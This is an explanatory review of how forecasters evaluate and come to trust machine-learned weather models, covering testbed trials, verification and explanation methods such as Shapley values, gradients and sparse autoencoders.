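Good overall scores are not enough to win forecasters' trust, as *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) acknowledges, so forecasters also want case studies. The paper describes the snowstorm that broke records along the US Gulf Coast in January 2025. AIFS predicted the snow ten days ahead, earlier than ECMWF's physics-based model, although its training data contained no clear parallel. The case is good evidence that a learned model can do more than repeat weather from its training data. It does not show how often AIFS succeeds in such storms, because the developers chose the example. A weather service could judge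 that more fairly by listing every extreme event since the end of the training period before looking at any of the forecasts. It would also need to include the times the model predicted an extreme that did not happen.

### Does forecasters' trust match a model's skill?

In *(Re)Conceptualizing trustworthy AI* (2025), Wirz and colleagues argue that trustworthiness is a perception that users form, and that developers cannot build it entirely into a model. CIRA (2025), a research institute in Colorado with a co-author on the paper, explains that even if a model meets every standard for trustworthy AI, its users will still judge for themselves whether, when and how far to trust it. Their judgment also depends on the situation, including how much time they have and how much is at stake.

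If trustworthiness is only a perception, the same slide could raise one forecaster's trust and leave another's unchanged, and better scores alone may not persuade forecasters to use a model. But the word then no longer distinguishes a model that forecasters trust from one that deserves their trust. A weather service has to know both whether forecasters trust a model and whether they should. It can measure the model's skill from past forecasts and ask forecasters how much they trust it. Trust is calibrated only when it matches the model's skill.

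Neither the US interviews nor the Norwegian workshops made that comparison for learned models. The researchers recorded what forecasters said about trust, and people do not always act as they say they will. Cains and colleagues recommend comparing their results with what forecasters do during real shifts. There is already some evidence that people's perceptions of a model can differ from its scores. McGovern reports in *Understanding and Evaluating Trust in AI Forecasts* that participants in a 2024 US testbed preferred the physics-based global model more often than it had the better objective score.

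Short (2026), in *Weather forecasting automation error type, reliability, and transparency affect use*, directly measured how much people relied on an automated snowfall forecast when deciding whether to close a school. In two experiments, with 208 and 163 participants, the forecast was either 70 or 90 percent reliable, and some participants could also see the raw data. People relied more on the more reliable forecast and made better decisions with it, but they still tended to rely on it less than they should have. The raw data seemed to help most when the forecast was less reliable, though this was only a trend.

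Such underreliance lowers accuracy. Suppose a person is right 70 percent of the time without help and overrides a 90-percent-reliable forecast in one case out of five, without being able to tell when it is wrong. That person will be right in 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 70 = 86 percent of cases, compared with 90 percent if they always followed the forecast. Overriding helps only when the person is more likely to be right than the forecast. Professional forecasters should be better at recognising those cases than people deciding about a school, so Short's result may not apply to them.

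Some working forecasters already appear to trust learned models for particular tasks. Hewson (2026) summarised about 32 responses to a survey of ECMWF's users early in 2026 in *UEF Feedback session*. A respondent in Hong Kong used AIFS for the tracks of tropical cyclones and the physics-based model for their intensity. Hewson approved, as long as forecasters check that the combination makes sense, because it could place a very intense cyclone well inland. A respondent in Finland said AIFS often beat the physics-based model, while another respondent had yet to look at it. These are short comments from people who chose to answer, so they cannot show how common these practices are or whether the practices improve forecasts.

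A model's past record can mislead forecasters about a particular storm. Bloomberg's *AI Lost Out to Traditional Models in Forecasting NYC's Blizzard* (2026) reports that the GFS, NOAA's physics-based global model, consistently predicted a major snowstorm for the US Northeast in February 2026, while learned models' forecasts were less certain. Many forecasters held back from predicting more than a foot of snow in parts of New York because they doubted the GFS after its past performance and no other model agreed with it. The city then had its biggest snowstorm in a decade. Their caution may still have been reasonable, since a model with a poor record that disagrees with all the others will often be wrong.

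It takes many forecasts to judge whether forecasters trust a model too much or too little. Remes and colleagues call for research into when forecasters' trust doesn't match independent verification, and a weather service could start collecting the evidence during a parallel trial. Before each forecast period, forecasters could write down how likely they think it is that the learned model's strongest wind will be within three metres per second of the observed one. If their estimates average 60 percent over 50 forecasts, but the model is that close in 42 of them (84 percent), they are trusting it too little. The service would have to count gales separately from ordinary days and pool the answers of many forecasters, because no one person sees enough gales in a year.

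## Testing learned products with forecasters before they are used for warnings

A testbed is an organised trial in which forecasters use experimental products on live or past weather and rate them. It lets a weather service try a new product on dangerous storms without putting real warnings at risk. A leading example is the Hazardous Weather Testbed in Norman, Oklahoma, whose Spring Forecasting Experiment has taken place every year since 2000, at the height of the storm season. NOAA's National Severe Storms Laboratory, which develops new tools, runs the experiment with NOAA's Storm Prediction Center, which issues national outlooks and watches for severe thunderstorms.

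### How the testbed works

Clark, Jirak and colleagues report in *Spring Forecasting Experiment 2024* (2024) that more than 160 forecasters, researchers, model developers, university teachers and graduate students took part in the experiment that year, 68 of them remotely. At nine in the morning they compared the previous day's forecasts with reports of tornadoes, hail and wind damage, the warnings that local offices had issued, and radar images. Each person rated the forecasts alone, usually from 1 to 10, and then discussed them with the group. Before lunch, groups drew maps of the chance of severe weather over the next few days. In the afternoon, many participants used the newest products to forecast the next hour or two, and participants rated those forecasts the following morning.

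The organisers also compute objective scores, for example by checking whether a model predicted strong radar echoes where radar later detected them. In 2024 participants rated the Rapid Refresh Forecast System worse on average than the hourly model then in use for every variable they looked at, and the objective scores were consistent with these ratings. NOAA had hoped to introduce the system, a physics-based model, in 2025. The organisers traced much of the problem to a formula for convection that wrongly suppressed storms on some of the most dangerous days. Clark, Jirak and colleagues wrote in *Advancing Hazardous Weather Prediction in the 2024 NOAA Hazardous Weather Testbed* (2024) that the finding would probably delay the model's introduction.

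In another comparison, participants rated one experimental ensemble noticeably lower than the others, but objective scores against radar showed that it performed about as well. The ratings were misleading because the organisers had calculated the ensemble's storm probabilities with the wrong threshold, which made them too low.

Most of this work concerns outlooks, which cover hours or days. In a separate experiment at the testbed in 2025, 17 National Weather Service forecasters tried three experimental satellite products in simulated warning operations, according to NOAA's *GOES-R and JPSS Proving Ground Demonstration at the Hazardous Weather Testbed*.

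### Seven-day forecasts in 2024

The Spring Forecasting Experiment first included global learned models in 2024. CIRA, a research institute in Colorado, ran three: Google's GraphCast, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and NVIDIA's FourCastNet v2. All three started from the same analysis as NOAA's physics-based GFS. Participants compared the four models' seven-day forecasts with the GFS analysis for the forecast day. They looked mainly at the pressure pattern and winds about 5.5 kilometres up, where meteorologists can see the troughs that set off storms.

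The GFS received a mean rating of 6.5, GraphCast 5.8, Pangu-Weather 5.4 and FourCastNet v2 5.1. The difference between the GFS and GraphCast was not statistically significant, but the other two models were rated significantly lower than the GFS. In results from Maria Madsen and colleagues that McGovern presents, participants rated the GFS best on 11 of 20 days and GraphCast best on 4. Working forecasters and the other participants both ranked the GFS first and GraphCast second. The learned models' forecasts also changed more from one run to the next than the GFS's did.

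The ratings favoured the GFS more often than objective scores did, and Madsen's group suggest that participants probably preferred its more realistic detail.

The participants' comments fit that explanation. Many found the learned forecasts too smooth and complained that the models often missed small troughs, especially in the second half of the experiment, when the large-scale flow was weaker and storms depended more on such features. GraphCast was the only learned model that predicted rain, and participants rated its rain forecasts significantly worse than those of the GFS. Its rain areas were too broad and missed the heaviest falls. The GFS did predict heavy rain at seven days, though often in the wrong place.

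A small calculation shows how a score and a forecaster can disagree about such rain. Suppose 40 millimetres falls in one grid square and none in the squares around it. A sharp forecast puts all 40 millimetres in the square next door. A smooth one spreads the same amount evenly over four squares, including the right one. The sums of the squared errors are:

- sharp forecast: 40² + 40² = 3,200
- smooth forecast: 30² + 3 × 10² = 1,200
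- forecast of no rain at all: 40² = 1,600

By squared error, the sharp forecast is the worst of the three, and worse than predicting a dry day. But it is the only one that would alert a forecaster to the possibility of 40 millimetres of rain. A forecaster who rates it highest is giving it credit for that alert, which is useful but which squared error does not measure.

The same forecaster could also be rewarding detail for looking realistic, even when it is wrong, as when a seven-day map shows a small trough in the wrong state. To separate the two explanations, the organisers could smooth the GFS maps until they are as smooth as GraphCast's and ask for new ratings. If the GFS lost its lead, participants had been rewarding detail. The organisers would then need to check how often the small troughs in the original maps appeared near the right place and time.

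The trial's design may have helped the GFS too. The learned models had trained on ERA5, a reanalysis from ECMWF, but had to start from a US analysis. The organisers judged every forecast against the GFS's own analysis, which is likely to resemble GFS forecasts slightly more than those from other models. They hid the model names in several of the 2024 comparisons but do not report doing so in this one. If participants could see the names, some may have rated the GFS more generously because it was familiar.

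### The 2025 trial, with the names hidden

A year later, in the 2025 experiment, the organisers hid the models' names. *Assessing the Skill and Sensitivity of AI-Generated Global NWP Emulators*, a poster by Harrison, Supinie and colleagues, describes the trial. Participants rated seven-day forecasts from five learned models: GraphCast, a version of GraphCast labelled with the initials of NOAA's Environmental Modeling Center, Pangu-Weather, Aurora and ECMWF's AIFS. Some runs started from the GFS analysis and others from ECMWF's, and participants compared each run with the analysis from the same centre. The trial also included the GFS and ECMWF's physics-based model.

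This time, all the learned models that started from the GFS analysis except Aurora received higher ratings than the GFS, and Pangu-Weather did best. Among the models that started from ECMWF's analysis, AIFS received the highest rating of all, and most of the learned models received about the same ratings as ECMWF's physics-based model. Aurora received low ratings in both groups because its maps were much smoother than the other models' maps and its winds were often very weak.

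Participants compared two runs of GraphCast, one started from ECMWF's analysis and the other from the GFS analysis. They found that the ECMWF-started run was better at placing weather systems and predicting their strength, while the GFS-started run tended to make the jet streams too weak. The 2024 trial had therefore tested the learned models at a disadvantage.

That handicap cannot explain the reversed ranking, because GraphCast and Pangu-Weather beat the GFS in 2025 even when they started from the GFS analysis. Hiding the names may have removed a preference for the GFS, but the weather and many of the participants had also changed, and the trial cannot separate these causes. Aurora's low ratings show that participants penalised smoothness without knowing which model they were looking at. Those ratings reflected more than taste, because weak winds are a real error.

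### The 2026 claims

In 2026 the experiment included machine-learned forecasts of severe storms several days ahead. *Identifying severe weather hazards further in the future with AI* (NSF NCAR, May 2026) announced that the testbed would evaluate NSF NCAR's entry, which uses the output of learned weather models to estimate the chance of tornadoes, hail and damaging wind.

OpenSnow, a commercial competitor, reports in *StormNet Ranks First Outperforming Google and Other Models* that its StormNet received the highest ratings overall, in every week and at every lead time from three to seven days. Participants did not know which product they were rating. The other entries included NCAR's, two versions of a system that originated at Colorado State University and the University of Oklahoma, and one based on Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2.

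The ranking is OpenSnow's claim about its own product, not a result from the organisers. NOAA (2026) scheduled Adam Clark of the storms laboratory to present the experiment's AI results at a meeting on 25 August. Even if the organisers' figures confirmed the ranking, they would not show that StormNet is a better weather model than Google's WeatherNext 2. WeatherNext 2 does not predict severe storms directly, so somebody had to convert its output into storm probabilities, and participants were rating that conversion as well as the model.

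High ratings reported by a product's developers are informative only with a comparison. *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (2026) reports that StormScope, a learned thunderstorm model, received a median rating of 8 out of 10 over 111 evaluations in one of the spring experiments. Participants clearly preferred it to WoFSCast, a learned imitation of the laboratory's physics-based storm model. But they did not rate StormScope against the physics-based model itself, the comparison a warning forecaster would most want.

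### What participants say makes a product useful

Ratings show which product people liked on a given day, but not what would persuade them to use it at work. For *An Assessment of How Domain Experts Evaluate Machine Learning in Operational Meteorology* (2025), Harrison, McGovern and colleagues surveyed 133 forecasters, researchers and students during the five weeks of the 2021 experiment. They asked each person how much various factors mattered in deciding whether a product would be useful in their own forecasting, and then how the answer changed for a learned product.

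It changed little. Forecasters and researchers differed more clearly, disagreeing about which factors mattered most to a product's success. A developer who relies on colleagues' opinions may therefore work on the wrong thing. The survey took place before the first wave of global learned models, so participants were thinking of narrower tools. Their answers about what matters to them may also not match what they do on shift.

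Madsen's group asked a similar question about global learned models in 2024. Knowing the developers mattered least to both forecasters and researchers. Recommendations mattered more to researchers and model developers than to forecasters. These results are compatible with the earlier interviews, in which 11 of 16 forecasters said that learning who developed a product raised their trust, because a fact can raise someone's trust slightly and still matter less than other factors.

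### Forecasting with and without a learned product

A product can be rated highly without improving forecasts. In 2024, participants rated a learned product that suggested where the Storm Prediction Center might need to issue a watch, which tells the public that severe storms are possible in the next few hours. They gave it a median of 7 out of 10 for timing and placement, but found that it often covered too large an area and suggested tornado watches too readily. Rating the product alone cannot show whether a forecaster using it would correct these faults or copy them.

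To find out whether a learned product helps forecasters, researchers need to compare forecasts that people make with it and without it. Flora, Gallo and colleagues did this with two groups in May and early June 2022, and report the results in *Exploring the Usefulness of Machine Learning Severe Weather Guidance* (2024). Both groups could use the Warn-on-Forecast System, a physics-based ensemble that takes in new storm observations and issues a new forecast every half hour. One group also had a learned product that used the ensemble's output to estimate the chance that each storm would produce a tornado, large hail or severe wind.

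Each group had two National Weather Service forecasters and four to six other participants. The researchers assigned people at random and swapped them between groups during the week. Both groups forecast the same storms on the same afternoons, which avoids the biggest problem with comparing trials from different years, that the storms differ. Participants mapped the probability of each hazard for two one-hour periods, and the researchers checked the maps against storm reports.

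One of the measures was the Brier skill score. For each forecast, the researchers take the probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and average the squared differences:

BS = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

BSS = 1 − BS / BS_ref

BS_ref is the Brier score of someone who always forecasts the average frequency of the event. If hail occurs in 10 percent of cases, always forecasting 10 percent gives a Brier score of 0.09. A forecaster who scores 0.072 has a skill score of 0.2, because 0.072 is a fifth of the way from 0.09 to a perfect score of 0.

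The Weather Service forecasters with the learned product had the highest skill scores for hail, wind and tornadoes. On another measure, which combined the share of events that forecasters caught with the share of their forecasts that came true, the product improved the forecasters' results by 20 to 25 percent for hail and wind. The improvement for tornadoes was more than 50 percent, but Flora and colleagues advise caution because there were so few tornadoes.

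The product sometimes helped forecasters catch storms they would otherwise have missed. On 3 May, it highlighted north-west Ohio, where the physics-based ensemble showed only a weak signal. Forecasters with the product included the area in their forecasts, and severe wind followed. On 26 May, the product seems to have helped forecasters avoid marking too large an area. Those without it drew an area six times as large as the one drawn by those with it, and one forecaster who had the product marked a small area that closely matched the damage.

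When the researchers averaged their maps, the participants from outside the Weather Service did at least as well with the product as the Weather Service forecasters did without it. That is impressive after at most two or three days' practice. But the averaging probably also improved the maps, and Flora and colleagues note that the Weather Service forecasters might have done better if they had had more experience with the ensemble.

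Another weakness of the wind result is that reports of severe wind are unreliable, because weaker gusts can also bring down trees. Flora and colleagues suspect that the learned product may be good at identifying these near-severe winds. If so, forecasters who used it may have improved more at predicting reports than at predicting severe wind.

People who had the product reported opening more other maps, although the researchers had expected them to open fewer. They were also not significantly more confident in their forecasts. A forecaster with a new product still has to check it against everything else, at least until they know how it usually performs.

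Clark and colleagues describe a similar trial in 2024 with a newer product, WoFS-PHI, which combines the Warn-on-Forecast System with ProbSevere, a learned tool that local offices already used. Participants forecast hazards up to two hours ahead, and others rated the forecasts from 1 to 10 the next day. The table shows how many points higher the forecasts scored with WoFS-PHI than without it, first for Weather Service forecasters with extra training and then for the averaged forecasts of everyone else.

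| Forecasts by | All hazards | Hail | Wind | Tornadoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Weather Service forecasters | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| Other participants, averaged | 0.63 | 0.31 | 1.02* | 0.53* |

*Not statistically significant.

The gains were modest, and the largest number in the table could be due to chance. More strikingly, forecasts for one to two hours ahead with WoFS-PHI received about the same ratings as forecasts for the next hour without it, and for tornadoes they received higher ratings. Clark and colleagues suggest that the product could give forecasters an extra hour, which might eventually lead to earlier warnings. In 2022 both the objective scores and the ratings improved, but the preliminary 2024 results consist only of ratings, so the extra hour is promising but still needs checking against storm reports.

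Both trials concerned severe thunderstorms, so their results may not carry over to flash floods, where the ground and rivers matter as much as the storm, or to winter weather, which usually gives forecasters more time.

### How a trial can mislead

The forecasters at the testbed are not typical, because they apply for a place and explain why they are interested, and regional managers choose among them. Flora and colleagues acknowledge that people eager to use new guidance are more likely to apply, which limits what their results show about the rest of the Weather Service, where a reluctant forecaster might ignore the product.

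Most participants stay for only a week. They may check a new product more carefully in that week than they would after a year, when checking it has become a chore, but they may not yet know how to use it well. In 2024, more participants turned to WoFS-PHI at the start of their forecast than in the middle or at the end. That may be harmless while they are still curious about it, but routinely starting with the product could encourage forecasters to anchor on its output.

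In 2022 both groups used the same website, and the organisers relied on an honour system to keep one group away from the learned product. Cheating would have made the two groups' forecasts more alike, so it would probably have hidden part of the product's benefit. Some participants also rated forecasts they had helped make, though most of the ratings came from other people.

The weather during a test is harder to control. While the 2022 groups were forecasting, their areas had 815 reports of damaging wind but only 70 of tornadoes. Tornadoes come in outbreaks, so those 70 reports represent far fewer independent tests. May 2024, by contrast, was one of the most active Mays on record, and strong, well-defined weather systems caused most of the storms. Such storms are easier to predict, so a product that did well that month might do worse in a quieter one.

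Participants also work under easier conditions than warning forecasters do. Facilitators answer their questions, and a false alarm in a trial does not send anyone to a shelter. In 2022, participants drew hourly probability maps of a kind that neither the Storm Prediction Center nor the local offices issued, so even a clear improvement in those maps would not show that forecasters would issue better warnings.

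A service could test that more directly by replaying past storms as if they were live. It could choose enough tornadoes to measure a difference, add days when threatening storms produced nothing, and interrupt the forecasters with phone calls. Software could block one group's access to the product and time each decision, which would measure workload better than asking forecasters how many maps they had opened. Flora and colleagues preferred live weather because forecasters may remember a famous storm. Replaying recent storms from distant regions would reduce that risk, but the service would also have to choose storms outside the learned model's training data.

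## Asking a learned model why it predicts what it does

A learned hail product gives a 70 percent chance of large hail in a county where it gives 10 percent on an average day, but the radar shows only a few weak showers. Testbed scores show how the product did on other storms, but the forecaster has minutes to decide whether to believe it about this one. If the forecaster knew that the 70 percent came mostly from a very strong updraft in the physics-based forecast that feeds the product, they could check whether any real storm was growing that fast.

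An explanation method estimates which inputs or learned features drove a model's output. Developers use these methods to look for faults, and they can spend weeks examining thousands of forecasts. *A Framework for Explainable AI in Weather Forecasting* (Essafouri, Seznec and colleagues, 2026) compares several trained models this way and finds systematic biases learned during training. A developer who finds such a bias can retrain the model, but a forecaster has to work with the model as it is.

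Forecasters and developers also mean different things by "explanation". Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024), in *Forecaster Perceptions of Trustworthiness, Explainability, and Interpretability*, asked more than 25 National Weather Service forecasters what "explainable" and "interpretable" meant to them. In the preliminary results, forecasters talked about their own experience with a product, its display, and whether they could use it in conversations with colleagues and emergency managers. The research literature on AI concentrates on technical properties of the model, so an explanation that a developer considers complete may be of little use to a forecaster.

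### Which inputs mattered

The simplest method is permutation importance. A developer scores the hail model on a few thousand past cases, then shuffles one input, such as wind shear (the change of wind with height), so that each case gets the shear from another day. The developer scores the model again, and the drop in skill measures the importance of shear. This is an average over all the cases, so the forecaster cannot use it to explain today's 70 percent forecast.

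Shapley values can, because they divide up a single forecast. They come from game theory, where they share out a team's winnings among its players. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, give the formula for the value of input i:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and f(S) is the model's output when the inputs in the set S have today's values and the rest have baseline values, such as averages. The sum runs over every set that leaves out i. The result is the average change in the output when i is added, taken over every possible order of adding the inputs one at a time.

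For example, a hail model might have three inputs: air instability, updraft speed and wind shear. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Inputs set to today's values | Chance of hail (percent) |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Instability | 22 |
| Updraft | 28 |
| Shear | 16 |
| Instability and updraft | 40 |
| Instability and shear | 40 |
| Updraft and shear | 46 |
| All three | 70 |

There are six possible orders. In two of them the updraft comes first and raises the chance from 10 to 28 percent, a gain of 18 points. In two it comes second, adding 18 points after instability and 30 after shear. In the other two it comes last and adds 30 points each time. The average is (18 + 18 + 18 + 30 + 30 + 30) / 6 = 24 points. The same calculation gives instability and shear 18 points each, so the forecaster would conclude that the updraft mattered most. The three values add up to 60 points, the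 difference between today's forecast and the average one.

However, the calculation required the model to predict hail for a storm with today's strong updraft and only average instability. Strong updrafts normally occur in unstable air, so the training data may have included no such storm, and the model's 28 percent prediction may mean very little. An alternative is to fill in the missing inputs with values that usually accompany the known ones. If, for simplicity, instability and updraft always rise and fall together while shear varies independently, today's value of either one implies today's value of the other. Either alone therefore gives 40 percent, and either with shear gives 70 percent. The Shapley values become 19 for instability, 19 for the updraft and 22 for shear.

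Shear now matters most, although neither the model nor the weather has changed. Neither answer is simply wrong. The first relies on the model's output for unrealistic storms, while the second can rate an input as important when the model ignores it, because that input is correlated with one the model uses.

The ambiguity disappears if the developer treats instability and updraft as one input. The pair then gets 42 points and shear 18, whichever way the developer fills in the missing values. But the forecaster, who suspected the updraft in particular, can no longer tell its contribution from that of instability. The developer can also drop correlated inputs before training. Higgs and colleagues describe a model of Indian monsoon lows whose developers removed inputs until no two had a correlation of 0.5 or more. This is harder in a global model, where temperatures at neighboring grid points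 are strongly correlated. Permutation importance has a similar weakness. If the developer shuffles only one of two correlated inputs, the model can still get much of the same information from the other, so both may look unimportant.

Shapley values also take a lot of computing. Three inputs make eight combinations, but 20 make more than a million, and a global model has millions of inputs. So researchers approximate the values or use a method that needs less computing.

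### How sensitive the forecast is to its starting conditions

The methods that need less computing use gradients. A saliency map shows, for each input xᵢ, the gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ, which is how fast the output f would change if that input changed slightly. Software can calculate the gradients for all the inputs in one backward pass through the network, as it does in training. The output has to be a single number, so for a global model the researcher might choose wind strength over one stretch of sea in two days' time. The map then shows where a small change in today's atmosphere would alter that forecast most.

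A gradient measures how much a small change in an input would change the forecast, which can differ from how much that input contributed to it. If very unstable air has already pushed the predicted chance of hail to 99 percent, slightly more instability barely changes the forecast, so the gradient is close to zero even though instability is the main reason for the forecast. A method called integrated gradients deals with this by adding up the gradients along a path from a baseline state to today's state.

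The choice of baseline can change the explanation substantially. Higgs and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Mamalakis and colleagues used a network to estimate a year's global average temperature from a map of that year's temperatures. The explanation for 2022 highlighted broad areas of the tropics and subtropics when the baseline was 0°C, but land and the mid-latitude oceans when it was the average for 1850 to 1880. A forecaster on shift might learn more from comparing the hail forecast with this morning's run than with an average day, since they often want to know why the chance of hail has jumped.

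Meteorologists had sensitivity maps long before learned models. They make these maps with an adjoint, a companion program to a physics-based model that traces the effect of small changes backwards in time. Higgs and colleagues report that in 2025 Baño-Medina and colleagues compared a learned model's gradients with those from an adjoint for the cyclone Xynthia. Both the learned model and the physics-based one were most sensitive to the same narrow filament of moist air, although the learned model's map was smoother. A forecaster with such a map could look for satellite readings in the filament and check whether the analysis had the moisture right.

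Other comparisons have found less agreement with physics. Tian and colleagues (2026), also covered in Higgs and colleagues' review, found that GraphCast's forecasts were about ten times too sensitive to moisture and lacked the sensitivity to upstream conditions that physics predicts. The gradients were numerically exact, so the errors came from what GraphCast had learned. *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models* (2026) measures the size of the difference between learned and physical sensitivities and the similarity of their patterns.

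Gradients can also expose errors in the starting conditions after the fact. Vonich and Hakim used them to adjust the reanalysis from which GraphCast started, which cut its ten-day forecast errors by 86 percent. The adjustment relied on knowing the weather that followed, which forecasters don't know when they make a forecast.

Software is making these maps quicker to produce. *GeoXplain* (2026) describes an open-source package that generates visual explanations on demand and includes an adapter for the learned model Aurora. Producing the maps faster would remove one obstacle to using them on shift, but forecasters would still have to interpret them.

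### Looking for weather inside the model

The methods described so far relate a model's inputs to its outputs. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers study the calculation in between and try to identify what the numbers inside a network represent. They developed much of this approach for large language models, and had not yet used it extensively on weather models when *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* (2026) introduced a program for viewing weather models' internal states.

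MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, studied GraphCast, which processes the weather on a mesh of 40,962 points covering the globe. At each point, the network holds 512 numbers, and a single one of them rarely has a recognisable meaning. The researchers recorded these numbers halfway through the calculation, using 40 years of weather, and trained a second network called a sparse autoencoder to rewrite them:

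v ≈ Wα + b, with at most k of the entries in α different from zero

The vector v holds the 512 numbers at one point, b is a constant offset, and each column of W is a feature, which is a pattern the autoencoder has learned. The entries in α are the strengths of the features. The version used to study tropical cyclones had 4,096 features, of which at most 32 could be active at any one point. This limit makes each feature more likely to stand for something specific.

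One feature became active around tropical cyclones in every major ocean basin and followed individual storms, including Hurricane Ida in 2021. As a cyclone detector, it had an F1 score of 0.48, where 1 means finding every cyclone with no false alarms. The best of the original 512 numbers scored 0.01. Other features followed atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of moist air, and the seasonal extent of sea ice, although GraphCast receives no information about ice. The ice result is only a correlation, and a feature that followed only the seasons could produce a similar one.

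MacMillan and Ouellette also changed the strength of the cyclone feature during the forecast. Ida strengthened or weakened along with the feature, while its track stayed roughly the same and its winds generally remained in balance with the pressure. With the largest increase, 50 percent, the storm grew out of control. This experiment is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that the feature affects the forecast.

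A feature can affect the forecast without having any meteorological meaning. Some of GraphCast's features stay attached to particular points of its mesh whatever the weather. When Gu and Last removed one of these in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models* (2026), the global error in two-day forecasts of the pressure pattern about 5.5 kilometres up rose by 19 percent. Removing another feature that covered a similar area had almost no effect. A display limited to features with familiar weather names would have left out the first feature, even though GraphCast's skill depends on it.

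Gu and Last also tried to correct GraphCast's tendency to make rapidly strengthening cyclones too weak. They amplified a feature associated with convection in seven storms. With the best setting for each storm, chosen in hindsight, the median improvement in central pressure was 51 percent. When they chose each storm's setting using only the other six, as a forecaster would have to, the median error was 7.4 hectopascals, compared with 6.4 for the unmodified forecast. A second feature, associated with low-level rotation, gave an error of 2.5 hectopascals. Ordinary statistical correction, which doesn't use the model's internal features, gave an error of 2.3.

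The true errors are even larger, because Gu and Last measured them against a reanalysis in which the storms' central pressures were more than 40 hectopascals too high. The work is useful for learning how GraphCast represents a cyclone. A hurricane forecaster who only wants a better intensity forecast would, for now, do as well with the statistical correction.

### Testing the explanations

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model did. Meteorologists cannot settle whether an explanation is faithful by judging whether it makes sense. A faithful explanation may look wrong because the model has learned something unphysical, and an unfaithful one may look convincing.

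A common way to test an explanation is to change the inputs it ranks highly and check whether the forecast changes more than when lower-ranked inputs are changed. In weather models, this test has the same problem as in the hail example. Changing the pressure at one point while leaving the winds alone creates an atmosphere that could not exist, and the model's response to it may reveal little about its normal behaviour.

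Researchers can also test explanations on a problem with a known answer. In 2022, Mamalakis and colleagues constructed artificial data in which the output was a sum of separate functions, one for each input, so they knew exactly how much each input contributed and could compare the explanations with those amounts. The design leaves out interactions common in real weather, such as shear mattering more in unstable air.

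Higgs and colleagues tested a case with interactions, the Lorenz-63 system, whose three equations from 1963 meteorologists use as a simple example of chaos. The system's path loops around one of two lobes and occasionally crosses to the other. The team trained a small network to predict the system a short time ahead, which it did almost perfectly (R² of 0.9999). They then used the equations to work out what each type of explanation should be if the network had learned the true dynamics, and compared the results of seven explanation methods with these references.

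The attribution methods fell into three families: plain gradients, gradients weighted by the size of the input, and methods that compare the input with a chosen baseline. With one exception, the sizes of the attributions correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the reference for their own family. Correlations with a mismatched reference were only 0.19 to 0.33. Two correct attribution maps can therefore disagree because they measure different things, and a forecaster given both would need to know what each one measures.

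The network's explanations matched the physics least on the lobes, where its forecasts were best. Small errors grow slowly there, so a network can have quite wrong sensitivities and still produce a good forecast. In the unstable region between the lobes, its forecasts were worse but its sensitivities were more realistic. If the same is true of full weather models, a forecaster who rejects a forecast because its explanation looks strange will sometimes throw out a good one, especially in settled weather. Nobody has yet tested this in full weather models, and the atmosphere is far more complex than a system of three equations.

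As a check, MacMillan and Ouellette also trained an autoencoder on a copy of GraphCast with random weights, which had learned nothing. This autoencoder also produced features with daily and seasonal cycles, evidently because the weather data contain those cycles. The features from the trained model corresponded much more closely to weather systems. Without this comparison, a researcher could easily have taken any feature with a daily cycle as a sign that GraphCast had learned to distinguish day from night.

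### Do explanations improve forecasters' decisions?

No published experiment appears to have given some forecasters an explanation of a learned model's output, withheld it from others, and compared the accuracy of their forecasts. The claim that forecasters need explanations is therefore still largely untested. *Using Machine Learning to Calibrate Storm-Scale Probabilistic Guidance of Severe Weather Hazards* argued as early as 2020 that building forecasters' trust requires explaining in understandable terms why a model makes a prediction. The guidance's developers were then working on displays that would show Shapley values in real time.

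The closest evidence comes from South Korea. *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model* (2025) describes an interface for a learned rainfall model, designed around what users said they needed. It showed how well the model had performed in different kinds of rain, how the model produced its output, and how certain that output was. The explanations increased users' trust and what the researchers call decision utility. But greater trust is an improvement only when it is warranted, and neither result shows that rainfall forecasts became more accurate.

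Users also preferred intuitive explanations to those from explanation algorithms, even for examples that should have been easy to recognise. This fits what the US forecasters said about displays and communication. A forecaster can tell an emergency manager that "the model does badly in this kind of rain", but would struggle to explain a map of gradients to them.

Short's school-closure experiments measured decisions, but some participants received raw data rather than an explanation. Raw data lets people check a forecast but doesn't show how the model produced it.

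### Reasons or a verified record?

The case for explaining a model's predictions to forecasters is strongest when the weather is unusual. Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems*, point out that developers build physical balances, such as the conservation of mass, into a physics-based model, so a violation means there is an error in its design or code. A learned model can only acquire such balances from data. It may satisfy them in every case researchers examine and still break them in the next storm, so good past results are a weaker guarantee than they are for a physics-based model. Evidence that the learned model gets the right answer for the right reason would give forecasters more confidence in it when conditions have little or no precedent.

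Bröcker and colleagues also expect the law to require explainability, citing the European Union's AI Act. They quote a recital, which explains the reasons for a law but does not itself impose a duty. Higgs and colleagues say the Act's transparency obligations apply to high-risk systems, so the legal argument depends partly on whether a weather model counts as high-risk.

Others put verification first. More than 200 experts discussed how to evaluate AI forecasts at a workshop in Montreal in October 2025. *Verification of AI models in Operational Centers* (Environment and Climate Change Canada, 2025), by the workshop's organisers, presents good verification as the way for users to trust and interpret both learned and physics-based forecasts. Forecasters already judge physics-based models in much this way. They know those models' typical failures from experience, and many want the same knowledge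 about learned models. Bröcker and colleagues themselves worry that learned models may have to meet a higher standard of explanation than physics-based ones.

A verified record has its own weaknesses. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction* (2025), the World Meteorological Organization's account of the same workshop, notes that many developers now train their models on the scores that others use to judge them. A model can then earn a good score by smoothing its forecasts. Bröcker and colleagues point out that most evaluations cover only a year or a few years, which leaves few severe storms to show the conditions in which a model fails.

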